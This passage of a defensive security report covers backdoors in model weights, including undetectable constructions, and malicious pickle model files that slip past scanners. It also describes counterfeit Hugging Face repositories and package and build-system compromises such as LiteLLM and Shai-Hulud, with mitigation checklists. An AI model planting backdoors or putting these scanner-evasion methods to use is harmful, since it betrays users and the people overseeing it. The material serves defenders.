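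The other version allows the detector to see all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose first weights are random numbers that training never changes. One of them has the form

*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*))),

where *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the random numbers and *wᵢ* the trained weights. The attacker picks values of *gᵢ* that look random but contain a secret pattern. Adding the key to *x* shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the final answer. Detecting the pattern is as hard as solving the lattice problems on which some modern encryption relies.

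The theorem shows that an attacker can build certain undetectable backdoors, not that every backdoor in a real language model is undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors it was tested on. Language models also have many layers, and their weights change throughout training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the version with visible weights a proof of concept, and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

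Later work comes closer to practical models, but still with restrictions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if honest developers also scramble their models with a cryptographic technique that is far too slow to be practical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a class of deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and its result holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. The paper also points out that, in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can manipulate the classifier at least as effectively as the attacker.

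Choudhary and colleagues come closest to testing the models that people download. They plant backdoors in ordinary pretrained image classifiers and hide the changes under random noise. They prove that nobody can efficiently distinguish the result from the same classifier with only noise added. An auditor who has the original weights could still compare the two and see that someone had altered the model, though not why. The attack also reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points.

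However, Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples cannot create a trigger rule with this kind of secrecy. The model must learn the rule from those examples for the backdoor to work, so a defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn it too. In experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

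The defender in Kaneko's proof needs examples of the trigger, which real defenders rarely have before an attack. The proof also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly, as a model's publisher can. A clean scan can therefore lower the risk from a downloaded model but cannot show that the model is safe. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not rely on detection, such as requiring developers to prove that they trained the model correctly. Developers would also have to prove that the random numbers used in training were sound, because the attack Goldwasser and colleagues describe tampers only with those.

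### Cases outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attacker using a backdoor in a language model's weights against real users. Hugging Face hosts backdoored models, but the known ones are research models. Microsoft's team downloaded two for its tests, and the model that switches to French has a harmless trigger that its developers planted for study.

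This absence is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Düzgün's scan checked for tampered templates and hidden programs, and would not have revealed altered weights. Still, criminals who want passwords can more easily use model files that run code when loaded, because these work immediately and need no trigger.

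## Model files that run code when loaded

A model consists mostly of numbers, but some file formats also store instructions for rebuilding it. The loading software carries out those instructions, so a downloaded model can infect a computer.

### What happens when Python loads a pickle

The best known of these formats is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. A model in memory has many linked parts, some of which only a particular library can rebuild, so a pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding them. A small interpreter inside Python runs these instructions in order and keeps its intermediate results on a stack.

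Most pickle instructions are harmless, such as one that puts a number on the stack. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the ones that make the format dangerous. One imports a Python function by name, and another calls the function with arguments from the stack. Libraries have good reasons to use both. For instance, a library might save the name of its own function for rebuilding a table of weights from stored values. But ordinary pickle loading accepts the name of any function that Python can import.

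Suppose someone inserts four instructions at the start of the router company's model file:

1. Import Python's print function and put it on the stack.
2. Put the word "hello" on the stack.
3. Take both off the stack and call the function with the word.
4. Discard the result and continue rebuilding the model.

When an engineer loads the file, "hello" appears on the screen and the model then loads normally, all before anyone has sent the model a question. If an attacker replaced the print function named in the file with one that runs operating-system commands, the attacker's command would run at the same point, with the engineer's permissions.

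Malicious code in a model file may also run only after loading. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face that spring. The code in 22 of them ran during loading. In the other 19 it ran only when someone used the model, so a test that just loads each file would have missed nearly half.

### nullifAI and the fake Alibaba packages

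In January 2025, ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face with malicious code in their pickles, a technique it called nullifAI. The code at the start of each file opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face uses to check pickles, had flagged neither model.

ReversingLabs suggests two reasons for this. First, PyTorch, the library most model developers use, normally packs its pickles into a ZIP archive, but these were in 7z format. Second, the pickles were broken, with invalid instructions shortly after the malicious ones. To test the effect of the damage, ReversingLabs made a pickle that created a small text file, then made a damaged copy of the pickle. Picklescan warned about the intact pickle, but for the damaged one it reported an error and missed the dangerous function. Python could not finish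 loading the damaged pickle either, but it had already created the text file. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, whereas Python carries out each instruction as it reads it.

Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of ReversingLabs' report on 20 January and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. ReversingLabs mentions no victims, and there may not have been any. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the 7z files, so a victim would have had to unpack them first, and the repositories did not imitate a popular model. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of a new method, so nullifAI is better evidence of a scanner weakness than of a successful campaign.

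The malicious models that appeared on PyPI four months later were fully functional. On 19 May 2025, someone published three packages with names such as aliyun-ai-labs-sdk (Aliyun is Alibaba's cloud platform). They were presented as tools for using Alibaba's AI Labs services but contained no such tools. According to ReversingLabs, two of them included a PyTorch model that the package's start-up script loaded. The pickle inside the model then ran an information stealer, a program that collects data and sends it to the attacker.

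The stealer took the user's name, the computer's network address and the contents of a settings file for Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. It also looked for the name of the victim's employer in the settings of AliMeeting, a video-conferencing application popular in China. ReversingLabs concluded that the attacker was probably targeting developers in China. *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025), a separate analysis by the security company JFrog, describes the same hidden code in two of the packages and adds that the stolen data went to a server rented from Alibaba's cloud service, where the traffic would look less suspicious.

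The packages were available for less than a day, and ReversingLabs estimates that they were downloaded about 1,600 times in total. The number of infected computers is unknown but probably lower, since automated services also download new packages. ReversingLabs suspects that the attacker used phishing to persuade people to install them, but this is unconfirmed.

ENISA's sentence about poisoned models and PyPI refers to this campaign. A package's start-up script can run code by itself, so the attacker probably used the model only to hide the malicious code. ReversingLabs points out that security tools were only beginning to look for malicious code in model files, which people thought of as data.

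### How much of Hugging Face still uses pickle

Kellas and colleagues counted file formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model only in that format. Repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month.

A newer study, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a much lower share, with pickles in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. This suggests that publishers now choose pickle much less often for new models. It does not show that overall use of the format fell by four-fifths in a year, because the study left out every older repository. The methods also differed, since Kellas and colleagues judged formats by file extension alone, while Qin and colleagues checked doubtful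 files. The older files are still online, and one of the new repositories with a pickle, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Very few of these files are malicious. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face, about one in 2,600 of those they scanned there, and none among 40,000 models on two other hubs. They classed only two of the 41 as real malware. One was disguised as a language model that would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was only 10.2 kilobytes. It opened a reverse shell and was downloaded 108 times in the three days before Ali and Case detected it. The other was disguised as a LoRA adapter, and it collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. Ali and Case continued scanning until August and found 105 more malicious models, including two that were real malware.

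### Why scanners miss malicious files

Most scanners read a pickle without running it and compare the functions it imports with a list of forbidden ones. But many functions in Python and its common add-on libraries can run a command or open a connection as a side effect, and a scanner flags only those its developers thought to list.

A pickle can also reach a forbidden function indirectly. GCVE's *GHSA-VVPJ-8CMC-GX39* (2026), an advisory from March, describes a standard Python function that finds any other function from its name. A pickle could use it to obtain any function on Picklescan's list of forbidden functions, and Picklescan would find only the lookup function, which was not on the list. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456* (2026) gives the flaw the highest possible severity score, 10.0. Adding the lookup function to the list would close only this gap. Another Picklescan advisory, republished by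 the security company Corgea, calls the blocklist approach "fundamentally flawed" because people can discover dangerous functions faster than anyone can block them.

Pickles in model files are often archived or compressed, so a scanner can also miss malicious instructions because it cannot open the format. The reverse shell with 108 downloads was in an old PyTorch archive format that the loading software still accepted.

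Ali and Case ran four scanners on their 41 malicious models. ModelScan detected 29% of them, Picklescan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%.

These scanners also raise many false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions. In a test by Qin and colleagues, Picklescan flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. They also inspected all 21 files in their sample of popular repositories that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and all were harmless. Most were image-recognition models that use a general-purpose Python function to put their parts together. Ali and Case combined the alarms from all four scanners for 10,000 models and found that only eight of the 565 flagged models were malicious. An engineer who has looked into dozens of false alarms may well stop reading the alerts.

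One alternative is to run the model and watch what it does. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, runs each model in isolation and records its requests to the operating system. A model that reads a file of passwords and then sends a similar amount of data to an outside server matches one of its 195 attack patterns. Half the models took 12.3 seconds or less to check. ModelShield found all 41 malicious models, but that total includes only models it found, so the result doesn't show how many it missed. It had caught five of the eight malicious models that the manual check confirmed. It cannot detect code that waits for a certain date or input, or that runs only on Windows.

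Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, works through a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then asks a language model whether the way the file uses each function makes sense for a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. It did much better than older scanners, but Qin and colleagues assembled the test themselves and included two attacks they had invented. The language model also reads text written by the attacker, which could in principle include instructions to the language model.

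### Lists of permitted functions

A loader can instead allow only the functions on an approved list. An attacker then gains nothing by finding an obscure dangerous function that is not on the list. PyTorch has such a restricted mode and has used it by default since version 2.6.

However, the list may leave out functions that a harmless model needs. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles and found that 15.4% had at least one model that would not load in restricted mode. Their tool, PickleBall, reduces the problem by building a separate list for each library, using the library's source code to work out which functions genuine models need.

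They tested it on 252 harmless files and 84 they had classed as malicious. Ali and Case later ran other tools on the same files.

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 75 | 16 |
| Picklescan | Mainly forbidden functions | 79 | 16 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | One list of permitted functions | 84 | 95 |
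| PickleBall | A list of permitted functions for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Behaviour while the model runs | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield scored low partly because of the test files. Of the 37 files it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful (16 only printed text), and one contained no malicious code.

All 95 harmless files that PyTorch rejected came from four libraries, and every file from the other twelve loaded. Restricted mode therefore causes no problems for many users. But Flair, one of the affected libraries, which is used for analysing text, switches restricted mode off in its own loading function so that its models will work. An engineer who uses Flair may wrongly believe that PyTorch's default protects the company.

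Restricted mode has also had flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that a malicious model could run commands despite restricted mode in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6.0 fixed this. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another flaw, fixed in version 2.10.0, which let a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. The record listed no known attacks at the end of January 2026.

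Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that used only permitted functions, but left open whether one was possible. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports an attack that gets past PyTorch's restricted mode and had a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners and other defences. A list of permitted functions is still much harder to get around than a list of forbidden ones, but a company should not rely on it alone for a file from a stranger.

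### Safetensors and what it leaves open

A format that has no way to call a function avoids the problem. Hugging Face released one, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file starts with a plain list of each weight table's name, dimensions and position in the file, followed by the weights themselves. The loader copies the weights into memory, and the library rebuilds the rest of the model from its own code. Independent auditors have examined the format's security, and none of the 41 malicious models used it.

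Older models need to be converted to safetensors, which carries its own risk. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 95.7% of the updates that added safetensors files in its sample came from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. Security researchers showed in February 2024 that an attacker could hijack this tool, because it had to load the original pickle to convert it. Publishers also often keep the pickle next to the converted file, so a repository with a safetensors file may still contain a pickle.

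Safetensors doesn't protect users from code that comes with a model. Some models have new designs that the standard libraries can't build, so their publishers add Python scripts. If a user of Hugging Face's software turns on an option called trust_remote_code, the software downloads these scripts and runs them with the user's full permissions. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. One of them hosts DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model.

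Scanners for model files are little help with these scripts because they mainly examine saved model files. Siddiq and colleagues ran four common scanners on the repositories, and none reported anything in the code that runs during loading, but this does not mean that the scripts are safe. General code checkers did find weaknesses. Bandit, for example, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, although more than three-quarters of its findings were minor style issues.

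Other model formats also contain more than numbers. Files in one format from TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, can include operations that read files or use the network. Researchers have used these operations to build models that leak files or give an attacker access to the computer. ModelScan and ModelAudit flagged some of these models but gave the same warnings for harmless models with the same operations. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack that used this format. Attackers have used tampered chat templates in GGUF files.

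Nor does any safe format protect against a backdoor in the weights.

### Counterfeit repositories

An attacker can also persuade the user to run a program instead of putting code in the model file. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). A counterfeit soon appeared on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how it worked.

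The attacker had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including a link to a genuine OpenAI document. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run one of two files, start.bat or loader.py. The Python script printed fake training messages to look like an ordinary loader. It then called a function whose name suggested that it checked the files' integrity, but which fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window.

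On Windows, the command led to an information stealer that took screenshots and searched for browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for remote servers. On other systems, the attack failed silently. Pinning the repository to one version would not have helped much, because the attacker could change the command on the text-sharing site without editing the repository.

The counterfeit reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The download count is therefore a poor estimate of how many victims there were, and users can't rely on a model's popularity to judge whether it is safe. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under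 another account that contained a nearly identical script. Several were named after well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Hugging Face removed the counterfeit after HiddenLayer reported it.

Even a correct name can be dangerous if someone else takes it over. Programs usually identify a model by its publisher's account name and the model's name. If the publisher deletes the account and the hub lets someone else register the same account name, the new owner can publish a different model at the old address. Every program that still uses the address will download the new owner's files. Pinning does help here if the program requests a specific recorded version, because that version doesn't exist in the new repository and the download fails.

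### Checks when downloading a model

Most of these attacks depend on a few habits that the router company could change:

1. Follow the link to the model from its developer's own website, and check the account name letter by letter. Ignore likes, downloads and trending lists.
2. Look through the files before loading anything. A file far too small for the weights it should contain is a warning sign, as with the 10.2-kilobyte "language model", and so are instructions to run a script.
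3. Download only the safetensors file and the settings it needs, and leave any pickle behind.
4. Keep trust_remote_code off. If the model cannot work without custom code, read the code, find out whether it downloads anything else, and pin the version that someone has read.
5. If there is only a pickle, use PyTorch 2.10.0 or later in restricted mode, and make sure that no other library switches the mode off. Scan the file as well, but do not take a clean scan as proof that it is safe.
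6. Load an unfamiliar pickle for the first time on an isolated machine with no passwords and no network connection. Run the model there too, since some malicious code waits until then. Save the weights as safetensors and use only that copy afterwards.
7. Record the hashes of the approved files and keep them in an internal store, so that colleagues don't download the model again from the hub.

HiddenLayer advises anyone who has run a file from the counterfeit repository on Windows to wipe the computer instead of trying to clean it, and not to log in to anything from it before wiping it. The owner should then change every password and key that was on the machine and end all open browser sessions, because a stolen login cookie can let an attacker in without a password or second login step.

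## Trojanized packages and compromised build systems

The router company can avoid most malicious model files by choosing a format that stores only weights, but it can't do the same with packages, because they are supposed to run code. It has to trust each package's publisher and hope that nobody else has changed the package before it arrives.

### Four routes into a project

**Lookalike names.** An attacker can register a name close to that of a popular package and wait for someone to mistype it. ENISA's *Technical Advisory for Secure Use of Package Managers* (2026) gives the example of crossenv, a malicious npm package that imitated cross-env. The installation appears to succeed as usual, and the only warning sign is the name. In slopsquatting, attackers register package names that language models invent. The fake Alibaba packages had names that merely sounded official.

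**Public packages that displace private ones.** Many companies keep their own packages in a private registry. If an installer searches both that registry and a public one, it may install the version with the highest number. An attacker who learns the name of a private package can publish a public one with the same name and a very high version number. The package name looks correct to the user, and only the version number or download address looks odd.

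In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds, which are test versions released every day, needed a package called torchtriton that the developers kept in their own registry. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and Python's standard installer installed the public copy instead. For about five days, people who used that installer to get the nightly build on Linux received the malicious package. When a program imported it, it sent login keys and other files from the user's home folder to an outside server. PyTorch's developers then renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI themselves.

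An attacker who steals a maintainer's password or token (a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password) can publish a new version of the genuine package. The installer shows the right name and registry and a plausible next version number. The project's public source code has not changed, so comparing it with the download could reveal the tampering, but few people do this.

**Compromised build systems.** The attacker tampers with a release while the project's own build system is packaging it, and the system then publishes the result as usual. To the user, the release looks the same as an honest one, including a valid signed record of where it was built if the project makes such records.

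When the malicious code runs depends on where the attacker puts it, not on the route. An npm package can contain an install script, which runs during installation. Code inside the library runs only when a program imports or uses that part. A Python package can also add a small startup file, with the extension .pth, whose code runs every time Python starts, even if no program uses the package.

### Ultralytics, from pull request to malicious release

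Ultralytics, a Python library for recognising objects in images, had almost 60 million downloads when attackers compromised it in December 2024, according to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*. The project published its releases with GitHub Actions, GitHub's build system, which runs a list of commands, called a workflow, whenever a specified event occurs.

One such event is a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. Anyone can open one, so GitHub normally gives the resulting workflow very few rights. Ultralytics used a different setting, pull_request_target, which runs the workflow with the project's own rights. GitHub has warned since 2021 about the dangers of using it with strangers' code, as *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) points out. The attack had four steps:

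1. The attacker opened a pull request from a branch (a separate line of work on the code) whose name contained commands. A workflow copied the name into a command line, and the build system ran the commands.
2. The commands could not reach the publishing credentials. They altered the cache instead, a store of files that the build system keeps to save time.
3. When the release workflow used the cache, the attacker's code ran and added a downloader for cryptocurrency-mining software to the package.
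4. The release workflow uploaded the package to PyPI as version 8.3.41.

The third step worked because GitHub shares the main branch's cache with other branches and treats a workflow started by `pull_request_target` as part of the main branch. An outsider's pull request and the official release therefore used the same cache.

According to the security company GitGuardian, the malicious version of Ultralytics appeared on PyPI at 20:51 on 4 December, less than an hour after activity began on the first pull request, which lasted from 19:57 to 20:32. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) describes how users discovered the compromise. One noticed that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and another reported that their processor was running at 100% after the update.

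The first malicious version stayed online for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42 came out three and a half hours after the first was removed and was also malicious, so users who upgraded quickly got the miner again. It stayed online for an hour. On 7 December the attacker published two more versions, bypassing the build system. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker had an unrevoked publishing token, possibly left over from before the project changed its publishing method. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that one of these versions was online for about eight hours.

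Ultralytics' chief executive called the attack sophisticated and said it had bypassed PyPI's signed records of origin. William Woodruff, whose company helped build the system behind those records, disagreed on both points. The records for the first two versions were valid and accurate, since the genuine workflow had built those versions, and they helped investigators trace the problem to the cache. The attacker had exploited a publicly known weakness with a ready-made script, which GitGuardian found was a copy of a researcher's published demonstration.

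Woodruff also said Ultralytics had been "very lucky" that the attacker only mined cryptocurrency. The attacker could have used the same access to put a password stealer on every computer that installed the update.

Other machine-learning projects have made the same mistake. JFrog's *pull_request_target Exploitation* describes a nearly identical branch-name flaw in Xorbits Inference, a tool for running models. A stranger could have used a pull request to get the project's passwords for PyPI and Docker Hub, a site for ready-to-run software bundles. The project has since fixed the flaw.

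### How one infected developer becomes the next publisher

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects that is installed about six million times a week. In August 2025, attackers got into its build system by opening a pull request whose title contained commands. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the incident, that these commands obtained a GitHub token with write access to the project. The attackers used this token to start the publishing workflow with an altered script, which sent them the project's npm token. On 26 August they used the npm token to publish malicious versions of Nx.

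These versions were online for four hours. Their install script searched each computer for passwords and keys, tried to use any AI tools it found, such as Claude and Gemini, and posted the results in a public GitHub repository. Two days later the security company Wiz reported a second wave, in which someone used leaked GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted over 190 affected users and organisations and more than 3,000 repositories (The Hacker News, 2025), but could not say whether this was the same attacker.

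In the Nx case, a person had to collect the stolen tokens and use them. Shai-Hulud, which appeared on npm the following month, did this automatically. When a developer installed an infected package, the malicious code searched for GitHub tokens and cloud keys and published them. It then used the stolen credentials to insert itself into other packages, so the developer was now spreading the worm, probably without noticing. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, a few of them from the security company CrowdStrike. By the following week the count had passed 500, according to The Record's *CISA urges orgs to review software after ‘Shai-Hulud’ supply chain compromise*.

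A simple formula describes how such a worm grows. Suppose an infected release reaches *n* computers before the registry removes it, and a share *p* of those computers holds a credential that can publish some other package. Each infected publisher then produces, on average,

*R* = *n* × *p*

new ones. With 300 installations and a *p* of 1%, *R* is 3, so the number of infected publishers triples with every round. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out. Real outbreaks are less regular, because one developer may publish dozens of packages and some packages reach millions of computers. But defenders have the same two numbers to work on. Faster removal and more cautious updating reduce *n*, while keeping publishing credentials off ordinary computers reduces *p*.

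After the Shai-Hulud worm, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, focused largely on credentials and outgoing traffic. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) advises organisations to remove unnecessary GitHub applications, turn on alerts for exposed secrets and block connections to a site the worm used. A second version of the worm still spread widely in November 2025. ENISA's advisory cites a Wiz report that more than 25,000 repositories exposed secrets.

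### The LiteLLM compromise

People install LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, 15 to 20 million times a week. The March 2026 attack on it began with another project, Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities.

A group called TeamPCP stole an access token from the Trivy scanner through a badly configured pull_request_target workflow. According to Akamai, the group used it three weeks later, on 19 March, to point 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Actions component to malicious code. A tag is a version label that its owner can move to different code, so build systems set to use the same version as the day before now ran the attackers' code.

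LiteLLM's build system also ran Trivy, without pinning its version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, say that all stages of the build shared one environment, so a compromised copy of Trivy could read the passwords for publishing releases. On 24 March, the attackers used those passwords to upload two malicious versions to PyPI, neither of which had a matching release on GitHub.

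FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy server, a component that many users never use. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth startup file, so the code ran whenever Python started, including during installation. Both versions collected login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. On a machine in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers managed together, version 1.82.8 also tried to read the whole cluster's secrets and install a lasting backdoor on every server.

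FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM in its product, discovered the attack by accident. A plugin in the coding assistant Cursor had installed LiteLLM as a dependency, according to the company's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Because of a bug in the malware, each copy of Python read the startup file and launched another copy, until the machine crashed. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said the attack would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug, according to InfoQ (2026).

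Published figures for the exposure time differ. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch gives 46. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is the most credible, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and has the records. FutureSearch's lower count of 46,996 downloads covers only its shorter window. A generous window is safer for searching old logs, and LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00 UTC that day, more than five hours after the first upload.

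Here too, the download count is a poor guide to the number of victims. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, was the first company to confirm a breach. It called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*), but nobody has published a list. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, and Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that this included customers' datasets. An intruder at a data supplier might also be able to change training data, but there was no report of that here.

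*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), drawing on an investigation by Wiz, describes how TeamPCP used the stolen credentials. The group tested which ones still worked with an ordinary security tool, and within 24 hours of confirming them it was exploring the victims' cloud accounts. A company that takes a week to replace its credentials after such an attack has therefore probably taken too long.

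The group also released a worm, CanisterWorm, which collects npm tokens from build systems. At the end of March, attackers used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions of axios, a very popular npm package. Google and Elastic attributed that attack to a North Korean group. The timing suggests that the token might have been among those TeamPCP had collected, but Hartman stresses that nobody has established its source. On 11 May, another attack, "Mini Shai-Hulud", produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. LiteLLM, which was by then watching for such attacks, told its users that it was not affected.

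### What ENISA's advisory covers

ENISA published its package-manager advisory the same month as the LiteLLM attack. It gives commands for selecting, integrating and monitoring packages, and for dealing with vulnerabilities. The advice is sensible, but it is written for people who install packages. It expressly excludes how maintainers publish packages and how registries protect themselves, which is where the failures involving Ultralytics, Nx and LiteLLM occurred.

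Some of the advice on selection would not have helped their users either. ENISA suggests choosing packages from reputable maintainers and considering popularity, but warns that popularity figures can be fake. Such checks may expose a lookalike package. But a hijacked package has a good reputation and real users, which is why attackers want it, and the most-used packages are the most attractive targets.

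ENISA also recommends running vulnerability scanners in the build system. Scanners help find old, vulnerable packages, but attackers got into LiteLLM through its scanner. A scanner is third-party software, and it often runs in the same environment as valuable credentials. A company should pin the scanner's version and keep it away from publishing credentials.

Most of ENISA's examples are for npm, which checks hashes automatically when a project has a lockfile. Python's standard installer, pip, checks them only if the lockfile contains hashes or the user asks for the check. Machine-learning teams that work mainly in Python could easily miss this difference.

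### Pinned versions and hashes

Pinning dependencies to fixed versions worked well against LiteLLM's malicious releases. The project's official Docker image was unaffected because its dependencies were pinned. Developers who installed from an existing lockfile and did not update it during the attack were also unaffected.

Many others had not pinned anything. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 152 minutes. The malicious versions had 119,000 downloads, which is 46% of that total. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version. This estimate assumes that demand was average during the attack.

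Indirect dependencies are harder to control. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) would have accepted the malicious versions. Their authors may have had lockfiles, but a lockfile protects only the project that contains it. If the router company installs one of these packages without a lockfile of its own, the installer chooses a LiteLLM version anew. Most authors have good reason to leave the version range open, since a library that requires one exact version is likely to conflict with other libraries. The company that builds the final product therefore has to pin versions for the whole dependency tree.

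Pinning a version number also protects less than pinning a hash. Until this summer, someone with a stolen token could add a new file to an old PyPI release, and an installer pinned to that version might have downloaded it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a July statement by Seth Larson, a PyPI security developer, quoted in Willison (2026). Larson knew of no attack that had used this gap. Companies that pinned hashes were never exposed to the gap, because a new file has a new hash. The common command `pip freeze` records only names and versions, so it does not provide this protection.

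Pinning does not settle when a team should move to a new version. If a team updates its lockfile while a malicious version is online, the lockfile records the hash of the malicious file, and every later installation uses that file. A team that never updates keeps every vulnerability that newer versions have fixed, which ENISA also warns about.

### Waiting before an update

One answer is to let new releases age for a few days. Python's installers can do this automatically by ignoring anything that appeared on PyPI too recently. PyPI uses three days in its examples, and ENISA lists a seven-day delay as an optional measure. In several recent attacks, even one day would have been enough:

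| Malicious release | How the attacker published it | Time online |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | Through the genuine build system | About 12 hours |
| Ultralytics 8.3.42 | Through the genuine build system | 1 hour |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 | With an unrevoked token | About 8 hours |
| Nx | With a stolen token | 4 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | With a stolen token | 2 hours 32 minutes |
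| Telnyx, another victim of the Trivy attack | With a stolen token | 3 hours 42 minutes |

The table somewhat overstates the benefit of waiting to install new releases, because people noticed all these attacks quickly. A miner that uses the whole processor and malware that crashes the computer both attract attention. The malicious torchtriton package was available for about five days, so a three-day wait would not have protected everyone. A patient attacker could also write code that does nothing for its first two weeks.

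Waiting to install a new release works partly because other users don't wait. Users discovered the Ultralytics and LiteLLM attacks by installing the releases, so if everyone delayed for three days, the discovery might come three days later too. However, researchers and security companies also scan new packages without using them. In the Telnyx case, reports from a group of researchers whom PyPI trusts triggered an automatic quarantine. Scanning may still miss well-hidden code that a crash during use would have revealed.

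The main drawback of delaying updates is that security fixes arrive later. ENISA's advisory describes a flaw in React, a widely used web framework, that received the maximum severity score in December 2025 and may have affected over 12 million websites. A site that waited a week to install the fix would have been taking a serious risk. ENISA's 2025 threat review also found that attackers got in through software vulnerabilities more than twice as often as through malicious applications. A company that delayed security fixes as long as other updates might well end up less secure.

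The router company does not have to treat all updates equally. Most add features or fix small errors, and delaying them a few days does little harm. Dependabot and Renovate, two common tools for updating packages, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. That seems the right policy for the company, provided someone quickly checks that each urgent fix matches a published advisory and a release on the project's own site. Ultralytics 8.3.42 is a reason not to skip that check. A glance at the version number would not have caught it, but a more thorough comparison with the source code on GitHub would have.

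### Install scripts and isolated builds

A developer can tell npm not to run install scripts. This would have stopped the malicious Nx packages, which ran their code from an install script. It would not have stopped torchtriton or LiteLLM 1.82.7, whose code ran on import, or the startup file in LiteLLM 1.82.8. Python's usual prebuilt packages have no install script to disable. ENISA warns that some packages stop working without their scripts and considers the measure more suitable for high-security environments. It is worth trying in JavaScript projects, with exceptions for the few packages that need their scripts, but it gives machine-learning projects little protection.

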